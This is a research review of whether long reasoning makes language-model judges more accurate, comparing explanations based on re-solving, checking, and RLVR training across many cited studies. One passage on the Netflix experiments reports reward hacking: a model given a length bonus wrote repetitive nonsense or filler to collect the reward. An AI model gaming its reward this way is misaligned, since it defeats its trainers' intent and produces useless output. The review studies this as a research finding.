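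### Whether judges use the answers they can find

The most direct test would be to read judges' reasoning and count how often they derive an answer before assessing the candidates, but nobody seems to have published such a count. Lu and colleagues came closest by searching models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models were solving problems rather than judging answers, so these figures measure only how often they check their own work.

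Another approach is to test, question by question, whether a model judges better when it can solve the problem. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this with 11 judges on 21 tasks. Each judge answered a question and, in a separate run, marked a weaker model's answer to the same question as correct or incorrect. For mathematics and exam questions, the marking instructions were to solve the question step by step and then compare the final answers.

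At first, the link looks very strong. On MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the judges had F1 scores between 86 and 91 on questions they had answered correctly themselves, and between 33 and 55 on questions they had not. F1 combines the share of answers marked correct that really were correct with the share of correct answers that the judge recognised.

Much of this difference comes from how many of the candidate answers are right. A question that the judge can answer is usually an easy one, so the weaker model has probably got it right too. A judge that marked every answer correct would have an F1 of 89 if 80% of the candidates were right, and 33 if only 20% were. That gap is almost as large as the whole difference, even though this judge doesn't evaluate the answers at all. The real judges also leaned towards marking answers correct. On MMLU-Pro, the share they marked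 correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related once a third is held fixed. Here *G* records whether the judge answered the question correctly, *J* whether its verdict was right, and *A* whether the candidate was right. If *r*(*G*,*J*) is the ordinary correlation between *G* and *J*, and likewise for the other pairs, then

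partial correlation = [*r*(*G*,*J*) − *r*(*G*,*A*) × *r*(*J*,*A*)] ÷ √[(1 − *r*(*G*,*A*)²)(1 − *r*(*J*,*A*)²)]

The subtraction removes the part of the relationship that runs through the candidate's correctness, and the division rescales the result to between −1 and 1. For example, if solving and judging have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and correlations of 0.5 and 0.6 respectively with the candidate's correctness, the partial correlation is only 0.29.

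Most of the real values were about that low. They ranged from 0.13 to 0.29 on MMLU-Pro. Across three representative datasets (MMLU-Pro, school mathematics and writing preferences), 25 of the 33 values were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5. The mathematics values are the least reliable because the judges solved nearly all of those problems, leaving few failures to compare.

A judge that only solved each question again and compared answers would show a much stronger link. For example, out of 100 questions, the judge and the candidate might both be right on 50, only the judge on 25, only the candidate on 5, and neither on 20. If they gave the same wrong answer on 42% of the questions they both missed, roughly the rate that Kim and colleagues measured, the partial correlation for such a judge would be about 0.7.

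The clearest failures occurred when the judge could answer the question correctly but the candidate had got it wrong. A judge that solves the problem again should find these cases easy, since its correct answer won't match the candidate's. Yet on MMLU-Pro, the judges scored only 0.46 to 0.75 out of 1 on them. Either they didn't solve the question independently as instructed, or the candidate's argument led them to an answer they wouldn't have reached alone.

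Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own answer from the separate run, labelled as a reference answer. Scores on the same cases rose to between 0.78 and 0.97. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, to between 0.41 and 0.59 on MMLU-Pro. The judges' knowledge had not changed, so they had previously failed to use answers they could find.

As the re-solving explanation predicts, the method also made the judge's verdicts worse on questions it had answered wrongly, because it now rejected correct candidates that disagreed with its own wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, supplying the judge's answer improved its overall score only if the judge could answer more than about half of the questions correctly.

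The effect was even larger on writing, where most of the partial correlations rose above 0.8, but the task was different. Another model had predicted which of two texts people preferred, or that they had tied, and the judge had to say whether that prediction was correct. A judge can easily compare the prediction with its own earlier one, which makes it more consistent with itself. But its own choice is still only a prediction of what people prefer, and no calculation can confirm it.

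All 11 judges were general-purpose models prompted to reason step by step, and models trained to reason at length may follow the procedure more faithfully. A long chain of reasoning could give the judge a worked-out result to compare with the candidate answer, as the supplied answer did here. Reasoning would then help most when the judge can solve the problem and do harm when it can't, as may have happened with the medical question about the tuning fork.

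## Checking an answer without solving the problem

A judge may find a mistake in a candidate answer even when it can't solve the problem itself. With a program, it can trace the code line by line or look for an input that makes the code fail. If long reasoning helps mainly by letting the judge make these checks, the gain from reasoning on mathematics and code doesn't depend on the judge reaching its own answer.

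Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the largest number in a list. One candidate program starts with a "largest so far" of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger number. This works on the list 4, 9, 2, but on the list −3, −1 it returns 0 instead of −1, because neither number is bigger than 0. The judge can reject this candidate without writing a program, although it has to know the right answer for that list. Checking often involves solving a small case like this, so it is not always clearly distinct from re-solving the problem.

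A judge that solves the problem itself usually errs by rejecting correct answers, whereas a judge that only checks the answer will approve a wrong one if it overlooks the flaw. This can happen because passing a few tests doesn't prove a program correct, even though failing a single test proves it wrong.

### Judging programs without running them

Code is the hardest case for the re-solving explanation because a judge can't check a program by matching it against its own solution, as it can with a number. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to competition programming problems. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the answers, so the mistakes are often subtle. The correctness labels come from tests, but the judges had to decide by reading alone.

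The benchmark has three tasks. In code generation, the judge chooses between two programs, one that passes every test and one that fails at least one. In code repair, the judge chooses between two attempts to fix a faulty program and also sees the error message. In test generation, each candidate is a test case that pairs an input with the output expected from a correct program, and the judge picks the one whose expected output is right. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and its score is the average, so guessing gives 50%.

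| Judge | Thinking | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 53.21% | 57.87% | 53.33% | 54.80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.32% | 65.90% | 53.15% | 59.12% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.23% | 71.52% | 54.05% | 65.60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 77.15% | 77.00% | 69.82% | 74.66% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.89% | 78.21% | 74.11% | 76.40% |
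| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79.15% | 83.33% | 77.32% | 79.93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 81.98% | 84.93% | 79.46% | 82.12% |

All the thinking judges averaged above 62%, and none of the non-thinking judges reached 60%, including 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically to judge. However, the thinking models are mostly newer and differ from the others in other ways too, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

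Test generation is the one task where a judge can compute the right output for each input and match it against the answer given. If thinking helped only through matching, its advantage should be much larger there than on code generation, where matching is impossible. Claude 4 Sonnet beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 24 points on test generation and 21 on code generation. The difference between the two Gemini Flash models was 16 points on test generation and 24 on code generation. Thinking therefore seems to help about as much when judges can't match answers, which favours the explanation that it helps them check.

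Jiang and colleagues attribute the advantage largely to self-verification. This is hard to confirm because they told the general-purpose judges to write a reference answer before comparing the candidates. A judge that did so could have used its program to predict what the candidates should do, which combines both methods.

Another of their experiments suggests that judges use the candidates to find out where to look. When thinking judges scored each program separately from 1 to 5, they often gave the correct and the incorrect program the same score. Qwen3-8B tied them on 51.6% of pairs and scored the correct program higher on 38.7%. Breaking the ties by coin flip would make it right about 64.5% of the time, compared with 71.2% when it saw both programs together. For QwQ-32B the figures are 69.4% and 76.9%. Seeing both programs lets a judge concentrate on the places where they differ, which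 it wouldn't need to do if it had already worked out the answer. The coarse scale may also have hidden some distinctions that the judges did make.

Judges that think still respond to more than what the code does. Removing comments, which don't affect how a program runs, lowered the average accuracy of 12 judges from 70.3% to 69.3%. That drop is small, and comments can legitimately help a reader follow the code. Which model wrote the code mattered much more. QwQ-32B was right on 88% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 61% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may have responded to differences in style, or Gemini's mistakes may have been harder to find.

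### How often judges verify

A more direct approach is to read the verdicts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used a questionnaire to review how judges had reached their decisions. Its questions included whether the judge had worked through its own derivation and whether it had cited what other models had said. This separates judges that verify an answer from those that summarise someone else's opinion of it. The tasks were competition programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

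When the judges saw only the problem and one proposed answer, most of their correct verdicts included verification. On the puzzles, the rate was 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78% for Gemini 3 Flash. On programming, it was 94% for Qwen3.5-35B, 67% for gpt-oss-20B and 61% for Qwen3-4B. Each rate is based on 51 to 89 verdicts, so the margin of error is 10 to 13 points. The rates don't measure how often judges verified when they were wrong.

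"Running its own derivation" covers both checking and re-solving, so the rates alone can't show which one a judge did. The direction of the judges' mistakes is more informative. Working alone, Opus 4.5 solved 28.8% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%. The stronger models whose answers they judged solved more than 60%, so a judge that relied on its own solutions would have rejected many correct answers. Opus 4.5 did tend to reject correct answers, but Gemini 3 Flash, the weaker solver, tended to approve too many answers. A judge could do that because it looked for a flaw and didn't find one, or because it simply trusted a plausible answer.

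A correct verdict is weak evidence that the judge verified the answer. When Elasky and colleagues added a second model's opinion of the answer, gpt-oss-20B's verification rate fell from 67% to 16% and Qwen3-4B's from 61% to 25%, but their accuracy hardly changed. The second model assessed answers about as well as these judges did, so they could adopt its opinion without checking and be no less accurate.

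Attempts to verify can also go wrong. The prompt for the programming judges required them to work through an example and to find a specific failing input before rejecting a program. It also told them to distrust the author's defence of the answer and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Removing these instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 from 66.1 to 74.6 when it saw only the answer. The judge tended to invent counterexamples in a sample of rejections from runs where it had also read other models' arguments, often after an arithmetic slip while tracing the code. The change barely affected the larger Qwen3.5-122B, and gpt-oss-20B did worse without the instructions, partly because it produced more verdicts in an unreadable format.

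Reasoning can therefore make a judge worse on a problem with a right answer even if the judge never tries to solve it, so re-solving is not the only explanation for such losses.

### What judges rely on without long reasoning

How much reasoning helps also depends on how the judge decides when it doesn't reason at length. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of mathematics judges, suggests that judges may then rely heavily on superficial features of the text. The judges were models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which wrote out some steps when prompted but had no training in long reasoning. They read two solutions to a problem and decided whether both, one or neither was correct.

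Stephan and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts of the four strongest judges. One set of classifiers used how often each word appeared in the two solutions. Another used only sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb, without the numbers or the argument. Both kinds correctly predicted roughly 70–75% of the verdicts.

This is less striking than it sounds. The four possible verdicts are not equally common, so always predicting the most common one might be right quite often. A solution's wording also gives clues to the problem's type and difficulty, which affect whether the candidates are right. So even the verdicts of a judge that followed the mathematics perfectly would be partly predictable from the wording.

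When exactly one of the two candidate solutions was correct, the judges did well if it came from the model that was better at mathematics overall, with Llama 3.1 70B sometimes approaching 100% accuracy. If it came from the weaker model, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincingly and so mislead the judge.

Another possible explanation is that the judge and the strong model make the same mistakes. A judge that solves the problem itself would prefer the strong model's wrong answer whenever it matched its own. But these judges don't seem to have made full use of their ability to solve the problems. Having the judge model produce its own answer and taking the majority of the three answers worked at least as well, on average, as having it choose between the two candidates. Lin and colleagues' judges also failed to use answers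 they could find.

If judges without long reasoning do rely on style, length or position, reasoning could help by giving them a better basis for their verdicts. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using Qwen3-4B on pairs of answers from RewardBench. They changed something irrelevant and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. In separate tests, they swapped the order of the answers, claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them, named its supposed author, attached a demographic identity to it, added a sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter, or had a second model lengthen the wrong answer.

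Averaged over these tests, consistency rose from about 85% without thinking to 91% with it. The largest improvement was against lengthened wrong answers, from 73.9% to 83.5%. When the order changed, consistency on mathematics and code rose from 76.4% to 96.4%, but on ordinary chat it was 95.25% with or without thinking.

We would expect this pattern if checking replaces superficial cues wherever there is something to check. It could also arise if thinking makes the judge more accurate, since a judge that can identify the right answer is unlikely to change its verdict when the answers are reordered. The tests show that the two improvements occur together, but not which causes the other.

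### Giving the judge a reference answer

Giving a judge a reference answer can help separate re-solving the problem from checking, because the judge no longer needs to find the answer but may still need to examine the candidate answers.

Jayarao and colleagues compared thinking with other kinds of help for Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The judges without thinking received 3, 5 or 7 labelled examples, a rubric for the type of task, or a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's four categories. "Reasoning" covers mathematics and code, and "Chat Hard" contains conversations where the better answer is hard to identify.

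| Judge | Condition | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | No thinking | 63.97% | 44.52% | 47.77% | 51.53% |
| 0.6B | 7 examples | 68.16% | 48.36% | 57.97% | 50.96% |
| 0.6B | Rubric | 70.95% | 44.74% | 43.99% | 51.73% |
| 0.6B | Reference | 57.12% | 45.83% | 49.66% | 50.11% |
| 0.6B | Thinking | 83.03% | 46.60% | 48.11% | 70.32% |
| 1.7B | No thinking | 86.45% | 46.60% | 71.59% | 65.79% |
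| 1.7B | 7 examples | 89.25% | 52.08% | 79.80% | 66.09% |
| 1.7B | Rubric | 87.29% | 49.67% | 84.46% | 63.41% |
| 1.7B | Reference | 91.55% | 49.56% | 67.91% | 74.41% |
| 1.7B | Thinking | 93.02% | 60.14% | 71.69% | 86.92% |
| 4B | No thinking | 95.11% | 60.09% | 84.19% | 77.06% |
| 4B | 7 examples | 94.27% | 69.41% | 91.69% | 79.15% |
| 4B | Rubric | 93.16% | 68.86% | 95.34% | 78.52% |
| 4B | Reference | 95.11% | 70.34% | 90.00% | 85.65% |
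| 4B | Thinking | 96.09% | 78.78% | 87.70% | 96.08% |

On mathematics and code, thinking was far more accurate than every other method at all three model sizes. It took the 4B judge 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as the plain prompt, while showing the judge seven examples took seven to nine times as much, including the computation spent reading the prompt. Extra computation alone can't explain thinking's advantage, because combining several verdicts from the 4B judge without thinking tripled the computation but raised its accuracy on mathematics and code by only 0.7 points.

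The exception is safety, where the two larger judges did better with a rubric than with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires applying a specific policy on what to refuse. The smallest judge did worse with the rubric than with no help.

On mathematics and code, the 4B judge was right only in thinking mode on 16.6% of items and only in non-thinking mode on 1.7%, so thinking corrected nearly ten verdicts for each one it spoiled. The figures were 2.7% and 1.8% on ordinary chat. They were 22.5% and 4.0% on Chat Hard, so large gains aren't confined to mathematics and code.

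The reference accounts for less than half of the gain from thinking on mathematics and code. The 4B judge's accuracy rose by 8.6 points with the reference and 19.0 with thinking, and the 1.7B judge's rose by 8.6 and 21.1. The smallest judge gained nothing from the reference but almost 19 points from thinking.

These results show that a reference can't replace thinking, but the decisive test is whether thinking still helps a judge that has a reference. The main results don't test this directly, because only the judges without thinking receive one. They do give a lower limit if we assume that a reference would not make the thinking judges less accurate. With both kinds of help, the 4B judge would then score at least 96.1%, compared with 85.7% for the reference alone, so thinking would still add at least 10.4 of the original 19.0 points. For the 1.7B judge, it would still add at least 12.5 of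 the 21.1 points. If thinking helped only by re-solving the problem, it would add almost nothing once the judge had a reference.

There are two ways to defend re-solving against this calculation. First, the references may be wrong, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them and nobody had marked them as correct. If a thinking Qwen3 judge solves some problems that Claude gets wrong, part of the remaining gain could come from better answers. Second, a small judge may need to think to use a reference, particularly when the reference is a program and the judge has to work out whether a candidate behaves the same way. That would explain the 0.6B result, but it would also support much of the case for checking, since the judge would be thinking about the candidates after it already had an answer.

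### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference is also of little use if the judge ignores it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving 13 judges false references. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the false reference might name another goalkeeper or an unrelated person. The judge was supposed to mark a candidate answer as correct if it agreed with the reference, regardless of the judge's own answer to the question.

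Comparing an answer with a supplied reference requires no problem-solving, yet many judges failed at it when the reference was false. With genuine references from SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen3-30B without thinking was right 98.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 49.3% when the references were replaced with unrelated answers of the same general type. Most of the errors came from rejecting candidates that matched the false reference. The thinking version fell much less, from 99.0% to 85.2%, and GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets.

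These judges compared candidates with their own knowledge even when told to use the reference instead. This resembles re-solving the problem, but it happened without long reasoning, and thinking reduced it. When the SciQ references were false, thinking raised accuracy by 36 points, although the judge didn't need to find the answer. When the references were genuine and the wrong candidates were plausible, thinking raised accuracy on SciQ from 91.7% to 99.2%. Laddha and colleagues found a 23-point gain from reasoning on WinoGrande, also with the reference supplied. At least some of the gain from reasoning therefore comes from comparing the candidate with the reference more carefully.

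Prompting a judge to reason was less reliable. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, it lost less accuracy to plausible false references on all four datasets. With random false references, however, its loss on SciQ grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points, because reasoning made it more likely to override references it judged absurd.

False references are unusual, and these results don't mean that judges generally ignore true ones. Lee and colleagues also selected questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the true reference, and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. On the dataset they report, this made almost no difference to accuracy. They take this as evidence that conflict with the judge's knowledge causes the failures, but it also implies that judges followed a true reference about as well as one they agreed with, even on questions they would have got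 wrong. Most of the failures seem to come from strong beliefs, which are usually correct.

Rejecting correct references is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Jayarao and colleagues' judges gained so little from them, although factual questions may be a poor guide to mathematics and code. A cleaner test would give the same judge verified answers with thinking on and off, and report mathematics and code separately. On mathematics, any gain from thinking that disappeared when the judge had the answer could have come from finding it, while any remaining gain would have to come from examining the candidates. Results on code would still be ambiguous, because even with a reference the judge would have to work out how each program behaves.

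## Whether training on mathematics and code carries over to judging open-ended answers

According to the training explanation, judges learn much of their skill at tracing programs and testing steps from RLVR, and the habits it strengthens suit judging checkable answers but not open-ended ones.

Training on mathematics and code may help a model judge mathematical answers but not open-ended ones. Both parts of this explanation need evidence. Solving a problem and judging someone else's solution are different tasks even in mathematics, so habits learned from one may not help with the other. For open-ended answers, the weak version of the claim is that mathematical habits don't help, which predicts no gain from reasoning on subjective tasks. The strong version is that these habits interfere, which predicts a loss.

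### Separating the training from the extra tokens

A reasoning judge differs from an ordinary one in two ways: its training has changed its parameters, and it writes more before its verdict. Studies often confuse the effects of the two. Suppose researchers had one model from just before its RLVR and the same model from just after, and ran both as judges with brief and with long reasoning. The numbers here are invented:

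| | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning | Reasoning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 70% | 73% | 3 points |
| After RLVR | 72% | 84% | 12 points |

Switching thinking on and off in the trained model gives the 12-point difference in the bottom row. This is a token effect, the result of writing more with the same parameters. Zhang and colleagues make this kind of comparison in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, so their results can't show how much of the gain comes from RLVR. The training effect is the difference within a column, which is 2 points with brief reasoning and 11 with long. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one combines the two effects and gives a difference of 14 points.

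The training explanation is really a claim about how much RLVR increases the reasoning gain:

increase = (gain from long reasoning after RLVR) − (gain from long reasoning before RLVR)

In the example, the increase is 12 − 3 = 9 points. The explanation predicts a large increase on verifiable tasks. On subjective tasks, the weak version predicts almost no change, and the strong version predicts a decrease.

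### Four yes-or-no tasks at Netflix

The most direct support for the strong version comes from *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, in which Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested judges on data from Netflix's recommendation service. The judge answered one of four yes-or-no questions: whether a user's query breaks the company's sensitivity guidelines, whether a generated response complies with them, whether the response's text adequately answers the query, and whether the title it recommends adequately answers the query. Human annotators labeled the data using the same written guidelines as in production. The tasks are subjective in that the judge must apply abstract standards, rather than simply say which answer people like.

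The two models tested were proprietary and unnamed, one general-purpose and one built for reasoning. The general-purpose model gave its verdict directly, after a short explanation, or after explicit reasoning in a marked section. Scores are macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Query sensitivity | Response sensitivity | Text quality | Title quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, verdict only | 0.901 | 0.622 | 0.892 | 0.513 |
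| General model, short explanation | 0.893 | 0.605 | 0.884 | 0.517 |
| General model, explicit reasoning | 0.887 | 0.619 | 0.876 | 0.520 |
| Reasoning model, low effort | 0.895 | 0.564 | 0.882 | 0.503 |
| Reasoning model, high effort | 0.874 | 0.580 | 0.863 | 0.502 |

Explicit reasoning made the general-purpose model slightly worse on three tasks and slightly better on one, with no change larger than 0.016. More reasoning effort lowered two of the reasoning model's scores by about 0.02, raised one by 0.016 and left one unchanged. Dong and colleagues report that scores varied by less than 0.01 between runs, but the judges always chose the most likely next token, so repeated runs would hardly differ. That figure doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different sample of items.

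The difference was much larger when the general-purpose model judged response sensitivity eight times and took a majority vote. Voting raised its score from 0.622 to 0.690 when it gave verdicts directly, but lowered it from 0.619 to 0.574 when it reasoned. Dong and colleagues suggest that voting reinforced unhelpful reasoning, which is consistent with how a majority vote cancels random mistakes but preserves those the model makes most of the time.

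They then tested two open models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen is stronger at mathematics. The table also gives each model's score after reinforcement learning with GRPO on the human labels for the task.

| Task | Mistral, verdict only | Mistral, reasoning | Mistral, after GRPO | Qwen, verdict only | Qwen, reasoning | Qwen, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
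| Query sensitivity | 0.707 | 0.724 | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Response sensitivity | 0.555 | 0.646 | 0.672 | 0.561 | 0.520 | 0.493 |
| Text quality | 0.402 | 0.465 | 0.490 | 0.458 | 0.512 | 0.558 |
| Title quality | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.535 | 0.544 | 0.539 | 0.519 |

Before GRPO, reasoning helped Mistral on all four tasks. It helped Qwen on two and hurt it on two, although one of those losses was only 0.005. Dong and colleagues call this a "reasoning mismatch". They argue that Qwen applies a rigid, proof-like style of reasoning to questions that don't suit it, while Mistral reasons more flexibly.

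Two models are too few to support that conclusion. Mistral and Qwen come from different developers and differ in their data and general training as well as in mathematics. Mistral also started lower on every task, which left it more room to improve. When both models reasoned, Qwen was still the better judge on three of the four tasks, despite its supposed mismatch. The comparison doesn't test RLVR either, because both are ordinary instruction-following models that reasoned only when prompted to.

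Mistral's results are more useful as evidence that reasoning can help a judge apply subjective standards, since Mistral gained 0.091 on response sensitivity and 0.063 on text quality. Subjectivity alone therefore can't be what limits reasoning on such tasks.

### How training made the reasoning shrink

The obvious remedy for unsuitable reasoning is to train the judge on the task itself. Dong and colleagues trained a judge this way with GRPO, rewarding each verdict that matched the human label. This is the RLVR method with human judgments used as the correct answers.

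Mistral improved on all four tasks. Qwen improved on text quality but got worse on the other three, falling from 0.805 to 0.749 on query sensitivity. Two variants of GRPO, designed to remove its length biases and stabilize its updates, recovered little of the loss.

Qwen's responses also became much shorter after about 70 training steps. On query sensitivity, their average length fell from 300 tokens before training to about 170. Dong and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". In mathematics, a model that skips the intermediate steps usually gets the answer wrong, so training preserves those steps. On these judging tasks, a quick guess earned the reward about as often as a reasoned verdict, and the model improved faster without reasoning than with it, so training reinforced the short responses. After the collapse, the judge scored 0.749, almost the same as the 0.748 Qwen scored without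 reasoning before training.

To keep the reasoning, Dong and colleagues tried paying for length. An unlimited bonus led the model to write repetitive nonsense up to the 8,192-token limit, and its score fell to 0.210. A penalty for falling short of a target length produced about 990 tokens of coherent filler followed by a guess, for a score of 0.760. The version that worked paid the bonus only for correct verdicts:

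reward = 1 + 0.0002 × length, if the verdict is correct and shorter than 1,000 tokens

reward = 1 for a longer correct verdict, and 0 for a wrong one

For example, a correct verdict of 900 tokens receives a reward of 1.18, while a wrong one receives nothing at any length. Trained with this reward, Qwen wrote about 980 tokens per response and scored 0.851 on query sensitivity. On title quality, where reasoning had not originally helped, it scored 0.572, compared with 0.519 after ordinary GRPO and 0.544 for the untrained model without reasoning. Length alone can't explain this, since the judge that wrote filler used just as many tokens.

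These results weaken the strong version of the training explanation, since the same mathematically trained model learned to reason usefully about a subjective standard once the reward stopped it from giving up. But the results don't show how much the reasoning itself contributed, because they don't include a Qwen judge that had the same training on the labels but gave its verdicts directly. Some or all of the improvement could come from learning how Netflix's annotators apply the guidelines.

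### Judging in character

Dong and colleagues also tested whether the style of reasoning matters. They had the general-purpose proprietary model adopt each of 1,500 personas from a public role-playing dataset, write brief reasoning in character and give a verdict. On one of the sensitivity tasks, macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 for the worst persona to 0.792 for the best. On title quality, it ranged from roughly 0.33 to 0.65.

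They conclude that much apparent error is a mismatch in reasoning style, and propose training a model to choose a suitable persona for each question. But a judge playing a strict moderator will probably call more queries sensitive than one playing a relaxed viewer, even if neither reasons at all. Testing the effect of reasoning style would therefore require also having the same personas give verdicts without reasoning.

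The experiment also didn't score the model without a persona on the same items, so it can't show that any persona helped. On title quality, most personas scored around 0.45, while the plain model scored between 0.51 and 0.52 in the main tests. The best of 1,500 personas will look better than it is if the same items are used to select and score it. The wide range of persona scores still shows that a judge's verdicts on such tasks depend heavily on whose standards it adopts.

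### What mathematical training does for other abilities

The Netflix study doesn't vary mathematical training, so evidence on transfer has to come from elsewhere. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues ran the clearest early experiment. Using only mathematics, they trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and other copies by supervised fine-tuning, to imitate solutions written by a larger model.

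Reinforcement learning and imitating solutions from the larger model's thinking mode both improved the model's mathematics, but they had opposite effects on four benchmarks that require little reasoning. These benchmarks cover conversation, common sense about time, instruction following and false statements. The average score across them rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement learning but fell from 45.7 to 21.1 with imitation.

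To compare such results, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index. For each group of benchmarks, they average the relative gains, where a rise from 10 to 15 counts as 50%, and then divide by the average relative gain in mathematics:

index = (average relative gain on other tasks ÷ average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

The index for non-reasoning tasks was +29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for imitating the thinking mode. Most of the positive figure comes from CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%. The gains on the other three benchmarks were 1%, 9% and 14%, and without CoQA the index would be about 5. Reinforcement learning on mathematics did no harm on these benchmarks, but the evidence that it helped is weak.

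Many small reasoning models learned by imitation, including the small Qwen3 judges and the reasoning model in Zhang and colleagues' Llama-based pair. If such a model judges open-ended answers poorly, imitation could be the cause, and RLVR might not have had the same effect.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated two other factors, the problems a model practises on and the way training scores its answers. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics, questions from many academic fields, or ordinary chat requests. Either a checker compared the final answer with a known one, or a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response. The last two columns measure chat ability as the percentage of comparisons in which another language model preferred the trained model's answer.

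| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many fields | Checker | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many fields | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

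RLVR on mathematics also improved chat, raising the Arena-Hard score by almost 38 points. Some of this gain may come only from learning to give complete answers, since the model had not learned to respond to users before this training. The gain also levelled off well below what training on chat achieved. A model trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

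Training on chat with a preference reward improved performance in mathematics almost as much as RLVR on mathematics did, although the model never saw a reference answer. This is evidence against the idea that useful reasoning habits come mainly from checkable rewards. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model's scores already reflect correctness and sound reasoning. If so, these habits are less specific to RLVR than the training explanation implies, and the main limitation of training with a checker is that it doesn't teach the other qualities people value in an answer.

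The size of chat training's lead over mathematical RLVR is uncertain because it depends on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced their original judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the lead on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 31.3 to 13.0 points. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that small changes to a judge's setup can move scores by as much as the gains that studies report.

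Yin and colleagues' models answered without a separate thinking phase, so their experiment tests the effect of training, not of long reasoning. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, examined both. They first tested existing reasoning models trained on mathematics, which did much worse at chat and creative writing than models they had trained for chat. Compared with the standard Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 (23.8 against 32.1) but higher on creative writing (60.0 against 55.0).

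They then trained pairs of models with a preference reward. In each pair, one model thought before answering and the other answered directly. With GRPO, thinking raised the average chat score by 3 to 8 points in all four pairs that had first learned from example answers. It raised the creative writing score in three of those pairs and lowered it by 3.3 points in the fourth. Long reasoning can therefore improve open-ended writing when training rewards better writing. This fits the training explanation well, though writing a good answer is a different skill from recognising one.

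### Training and reasoning on subjective labels

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, studied a task closer to judging. They compared DeepSeek-R1 series reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models, at sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The material included hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot answers. In the main tests, the models estimated what share of annotators would choose a given label.

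On items where annotators were sharply divided, the R1 models came closer to the true shares in only 18% of the matched comparisons. But the ordinary models came closer with step-by-step reasoning than without it in 70% of comparisons. Forcing the R1 models to keep thinking after they had tried to stop made no reliable difference on these items. This points to a problem in how the R1 models had learned to reason, rather than in reasoning itself.

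Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two largest models diverged. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model considered how people with different backgrounds might react. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single correct answer may cause this. However, most of the R1 models were trained to imitate the largest one, so imitation could again explain part of the difference.

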